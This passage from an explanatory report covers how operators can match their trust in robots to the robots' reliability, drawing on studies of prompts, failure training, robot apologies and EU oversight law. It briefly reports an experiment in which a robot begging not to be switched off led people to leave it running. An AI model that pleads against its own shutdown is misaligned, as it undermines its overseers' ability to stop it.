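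A fleet is likely to affect remote operators most. Wang and colleagues distinguish teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, from supervisory control, in which the robot runs by itself. A person steering a robot usually has to pay attention for it to get anywhere, whereas a supervised robot carries on even if the person's attention wanders. A company that moves its operators from steering one robot to supervising ten therefore removes one reason they had to keep watching.

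The circuit-board experiment is some of the closest evidence on this kind of work, because participants sat behind a partition and saw the robot's findings only on a screen. In the server-guarding experiment, people with real robots also relied heavily on video feeds. Neither study varied how many robots one person watched, or compared a remote operator with someone standing beside the machine.

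## Ways to match an operator's trust to the machine's reliability

An operator can trust a robot too much on some tasks and too little on others, so raising or lowering their overall trust may do as much harm as good. To find out whether a change helps, a company has to compare what its operators do with how well the robot performs.

### Measuring calibration

A manager could record how often the robot does each task properly and how often the operator checks the result. Suppose a cleaning robot fails once in 100 runs on hard floors and once in 10 on carpet, and the operator checks a tenth of the runs on each. The operator is treating the two floors alike, although the robot fails ten times as often on carpet. The right amount of checking also depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how long a check takes.

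Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, use another standard, based on whether the person or the machine would do the task better. They define overtrust as expecting the machine to do better than you would when it will actually do worse. Researchers can infer people's expectations from whether they hand over the task, without a questionnaire. But people also hand over tasks because the machine is faster or because they are busy. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting for this by multiplying the person's own chance of success by a factor below 1. A safety driver who wanted to watch television would also get a low factor, so an employer would have to decide which reasons should lower it.

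These comparisons don't show why an operator misses faults. To find out, the company can plant faults and record which runs the operator stops. For example, a hospital might plant 20 faults among 200 cleaning runs before a training course and again after it.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs stopped | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Normal runs stopped | 18 of 180 (10%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
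| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| Intervention threshold | about 18% | about 6% |

To get d′, the hospital converts each percentage to a position on a standard bell curve and subtracts one from the other. Before the course, 70% corresponds to 0.524 and 10% to −1.282, so d′ is 1.81. The operator's cut-off lies 1.282 standard deviations above the average normal run, and evidence of that strength is about twice as likely on a faulty run as on a normal one. The odds of a fault are 1 to 9 before the operator looks, so they are about 2 to 9 at the cut-off, a probability of about 18%. This assumes that the operator knows the fault rate.

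The operator catches more faults after the course, but mainly because they stop the robot more readily. They are only slightly better at telling faulty runs from normal ones. A trust questionnaire would measure neither change. However, 20 faults give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. A true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85% could plausibly produce 14 detections out of 20.

Seeding faults raises the fault rate operators see, so they may trust the robot less than its reliability warrants, and they may mistake a real emergency for a test. A planted fault could also cause damage, as when a loose hose floods a kitchen. To avoid such damage, the company could insert recordings of past faults into the camera feed for remote operators and use harmless faults on site, such as an unswept strip of floor.

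### Reliability displays and prompts

Telling operators how reliable the machine is at the moment can help them calibrate their trust. Okamura and Yamada cite work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated information about a system's confidence improved both calibration and performance. They also cite studies in which displays of a self-driving car's uncertainty helped people maintain appropriate trust. In their own experiment, though, a display made little difference.

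Participants used a web browser to fly a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspect a picture of the road themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After the sixth checkpoint, a thunderstorm began and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout.

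One group had only this indicator. The other four groups also got a prompt if they chose automatic inspection in the storm and had done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The storm figures below cover the six checkpoints where prompts could appear.

| Prompt | People | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct reports in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
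| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without prompts didn't inspect significantly more by hand in the storm, even though they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. The written warning, which told people their choice "might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. It also raised d′ for the person and drone together from 0.38 to 0.92 (p = 0.04), but the groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly.

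The prompt seems to have worked by getting people to inspect more checkpoints by hand, not by making them better at spotting potholes. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. At that rate, a group that inspected 63% of checkpoints by hand should get about 73% of its reports right, and a group that inspected 22% should get about 58%. Both figures are close to the actual results.

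Participants may also have obeyed the warning without changing their opinion of the drone. The pothole results leave out 78 of the 194 participants because they flew off course and ran out of time. The weather did not improve again, so the researchers could not test whether people would go back to automatic inspection once it was reliable enough to trust. Another paper, Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), deals with under-trust as well as over-trust.

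Such prompts are hard to use on real robots mainly because the software has to detect when the machine has become unreliable. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves. The Uber test car's software, by contrast, kept misclassifying the pedestrian and couldn't have given a useful warning about a problem it didn't detect. Operators who have learned to wait for prompts might be especially careless then. Designers could base prompts partly on conditions that often cause trouble, such as a dirty camera, an unfamiliar building or a recent software update. They would also have to keep prompts rare, or operators may dismiss them without reading them, as users of software agents do with requests for permission.

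The drone existed only on a screen, and the experiment didn't test whether its body affected how much people relied on it. The prompts targeted excessive reliance, not sympathy.

### Training that includes failures

People who have seen a machine fail may know better when to expect trouble. Adami, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 50 construction workers to learn to operate a demolition robot either in virtual reality or in person. Each course took about two hours. Their study, *Impact of VR-Based Training on Human–Robot Interaction for Remote Operating Construction Robots*, is one of the few randomised trials with a real robot.

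The virtual-reality trainees used the robot's real controller and could safely make mistakes that would be dangerous with a real robot. For example, they could lower a stabilising leg onto the robot's power cable, or tip the robot over by moving it with its arm in the wrong position. The in-person trainees learned the same material in groups of about six, but had less time with the robot and couldn't experiment as freely.

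Average trust rose from 2.81 to 4.19 out of 5 after the virtual-reality course and from 2.88 to 3.40 after the in-person one. The workers then operated the real robot, pausing partway through to answer questions about their surroundings, such as whether the cable was near a sharp object and whether the arm would hit anything. The virtual-reality group averaged 0.98 out of 1, and the in-person group averaged 0.86.

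Training that included failures therefore raised trust more than training that didn't. This makes sense because the failures came from the trainees' own mistakes, which they learned to avoid, and not from an unreliable robot. Adami and colleagues didn't vary the robot's reliability or measure calibration, so nobody can tell whether a trust score of 4.19 was more accurate than 3.40.

The better awareness of hazards is more encouraging for supervision, because an operator who knows where the cable is can act before the robot damages it. But the virtual-reality course also included more practice and a test after each module, so the failures may not explain its success. The workers steered the robot themselves, so the results may not apply to people who supervise an autonomous one.

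For that job, trainees would need to see the robot's own failures. They might watch it misread a glass door or keep mopping with a loose hose, and then take a test with deliberately planted faults alongside people who had trained without seeing failures. Adami and colleagues describe a method by Freedy and colleagues that could make the training more specific. It compares an operator's decisions about when to rely on a robot with an expert's, so a trainer could see whether someone steps in too late on stairs and too early on ramps.

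Failure training could also make people too cautious. A trainee who sees ten breakdowns in an afternoon may expect the robot to break down far more often than it will. Trainers should therefore tell people the real fault rate and include plenty of normal runs. They would also have to repeat the training after a major software update.

### Honest appearance and behaviour

Some designs encourage people to expect more than a robot can do. In *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues describe a robot that says "Hi, how are you?" but can't understand the reply, and another that can tutor a child but wouldn't notice the child choking on a toy. In people, these abilities usually go together, so it is natural to assume that a robot with one also has the other. Malle and colleagues recommend what the designer Dieter Rams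 called honest design, which doesn't make a product seem more capable than it is.

Malle and colleagues report that a torso, arms and fingers lead people to think a robot can perceive, learn and act, while eyelashes, skin and clothes suggest that it has feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Removing a cleaning robot's cartoon face may therefore reduce people's sympathy for it, but they may still overestimate what it can do with its arms.

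Written instructions may not correct these expectations. Malle and colleagues say people won't read a manual, and they doubt even an explanation during training can override the impression made by eyes, speech and self-propelled movement. In a study they cite, children who had seen a robot's mechanical side treated it in the same social ways as other children did. This is only indirect evidence about overtrust, since a child can chat to a machine without misjudging what it can do.

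A more promising approach is for the robot to mention a limit when it matters. For example, a robot about to clean up after a breakage could announce that it can't detect broken glass. Malle and colleagues warn that talking about limits can backfire by making people suspect a problem, but in this case a supervisor should suspect one. Their chapter argues from earlier research and doesn't test these designs.

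The drone experiment provides a little evidence on appearance. In the storm, people who saw the cartoon eyes carried out manual inspections less often than those who saw the written warning (37% compared with 63%). But the eyes may not have been the problem, because the written warning also told people what was wrong, and the plain red triangle did no better than the eyes.

The evidence is stronger against designing robots to show distress when someone stops them. In Horstmann and colleagues' switch-off experiment, people were much more likely to leave the robot on if it begged them to. Leaving out such pleas is the clearest way to reduce how much sympathy affects the decision to stop a robot, but people may still sympathise with a robot that makes none, such as a silent cleaning robot.

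Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers can deceive people through negligence as well as on purpose, and that they should counteract anthropomorphism they didn't intend to encourage. But a plainer design could have drawbacks. Passers-by may be less willing to free a robot that looks like a box, and co-workers may enjoy its company less. Removing signs of effort could even make operators less attentive if commitment to a hard-working partner helps people stay alert, though this is largely untested. Designers can partly avoid this dilemma by keeping signs that are informative, such as a pause that reliably means the robot is unsure.

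### Work rules

An operator deciding on the spot whether to stop a robot may give it the benefit of the doubt if it seems to be trying hard. Setting stop criteria in advance makes this less likely. For example, a company could require operators to stop a mopping robot whenever water spreads beyond the area it is cleaning. The company can set the criterion by weighing the consequences of a missed fault against those of a needless stop, as in the earlier threshold calculation. Since nobody can foresee every fault, operators should also be free to stop the robot for other reasons.

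A second person can catch what the first misses, but only if they check the work themselves. In the circuit-board study, people who worked after a robot found fewer defects than people who worked alone. A second supervisor should therefore judge the run before seeing the first one's verdict.

Suppose two supervisors are both as reluctant to interrupt as the one in the earlier example, who missed 37% of faults and needlessly stopped 12% of normal runs. If their errors are independent and either of them can stop the robot, together they will miss about 14% of faults and needlessly stop about 22% of normal runs. The cost of errors per 1,000 runs falls from about 1,050 units to about 560, excluding the second supervisor's pay. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because both might overlook the same hidden fault or feel sorry for the same robot.

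Under the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on certain biometric identifications until at least two competent people have separately confirmed them, according to *Article 14*, an online guide to the law's rules on human oversight. The requirement doesn't apply to uses such as policing and border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Rotating operators limits how long each person has to watch, which should help because attention tends to decline during a long watch. It also gives people less time to become attached to a particular machine. But someone who has watched the same robot for months may recognise an unusual noise that a newcomer would ignore, and people may forget to pass on a warning at a handover. A company could rotate people within a small team so that everyone stays familiar with the robot.

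The company could also have people who don't work beside the robot judge its record. A cleaner who has named the robot and rescues it every morning may describe its missed corners as a quirk, while a reviewer who sees only a list of them has less reason to excuse them. Aroyo and colleagues mention a related concern about powered exoskeletons for children, whose parents may be too emotionally invested to judge the risks properly. The parents are attached to the child rather than the machine, but in both cases the people closest to the machine are not always the best people to judge it.

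Co-workers still need the power to stop the robot, because they may be the first to smell a burning motor. The reviewer would decide whether the company should repair the robot, restrict it or keep using it.

The evidence for these rules comes mainly from inspection research and from accidents such as the Uber crash. Whether the rules would counteract sympathy for a robot can only be inferred. The table compares the evidence for these rules with the evidence for the other measures.

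| Measure | Evidence | Machine tested | Aimed at sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability display | Little change in reliance (Okamura and Yamada) | Simulated drone | No |
| Prompt after a doubtful choice | More checks by hand (Okamura and Yamada) | Simulated drone | No |
| Training with failures | More trust and awareness; calibration not measured (Adami and colleagues) | Real demolition robot under remote control | No |
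| Robot that mentions its limits | Argument from earlier research (Malle and colleagues) | None | No |
| No distress when stopped | People more willing to switch off a harmless robot (Horstmann and colleagues) | Real humanoid robot | Yes |
| Fixed stop criteria, independent checks and rotation | Inspection research and accidents | Mostly other automation | Only incidentally |
| Separate reviewers | Reasoning about attachment | None | Yes |

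### When an apology restores too much trust

A robot can win back trust after an error without becoming more reliable. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) with 30 students and a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task the robot delivered foam blocks, and in the other it reported how many bricks were in storage. In each task, it first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

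In the delivery task, average trust rose from 65.3 out of 100 to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology. The robot regained 44% of the trust it had lost by failing, compared with 38% in the counting task. Every participant saw the apology, so some of the recovery may have happened because time had passed or because the researchers asked the question again.

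People partly distinguished the robot's politeness from its competence. In the delivery task, ratings of its warmth and communication recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. The trust questionnaire included both kinds of rating, so friendliness could raise the total. An employer who looked only at the total might conclude that operators had regained confidence in the robot's work when they mainly found it pleasant again.

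The students had no new evidence that the robot would do better next time. A robot that drops one tray in five will still do so after a convincing apology, but an operator whose trust has recovered may go back to watching it less closely. Apologies also restored trust in robots during simulated evacuations, where following an unreliable robot could be dangerous.

A robot's apology can be informative if the robot apologises only after detecting its own mistake. A robot that detects its errors can report them, which makes it safer to supervise than one that fails without detecting the failure. In their experiment, however, Naderi and colleagues scripted both the failure and the apology.

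The apology's effect also seemed to vary between people. Naderi and colleagues compared the five participants with the most positive attitudes to robots and the five with the most negative ones, and the apology didn't clearly restore trust in either group. It raised trust among 18- to 24-year-olds, but the gain soon faded. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that a company can't count on an apology to have the same effect on every operator.

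Evidence of improvement is a better basis for restoring trust than an apology. After fixing the robot's gripper, a technician could tell the operator what was wrong, and the operator could check every delivery until the robot has built up a new track record. This takes longer, because even 30 faultless deliveries in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

### What EU law requires

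The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it, detect anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency towards automation bias. Automation bias means relying too readily on a machine's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the part on automation bias particularly concerns systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

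People who know about automation bias can still misjudge how much to trust a machine. The drone's indicator showed that the drone had become less reliable, but without a prompt people carried on much as before. A provider could perhaps satisfy the wording with a warning during training, even if operators then relied on the machine as heavily as ever. The wording also fits excessive reliance better than sympathy, since someone who hesitates to interrupt a robot that seems to be working hard may not be relying on its output at all.

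These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Many robots will come under a separate law. According to an official memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly website, the AI Act would originally have applied its high-risk requirements directly to machinery containing AI. After a 2026 amendment, those requirements will instead appear in the EU's Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment, says the European Commission must carry over the part of the Act that includes the human oversight rules. EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, gives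 the deadline as 2 August 2028 and notes that the rules' effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only automates a task or makes it more convenient doesn't qualify, even inside a regulated product. The program that plans a cleaning robot's route might fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that stops the robot from hitting people could be subject to them. An operator could overtrust either program, but the duty on automation bias might cover only the second.
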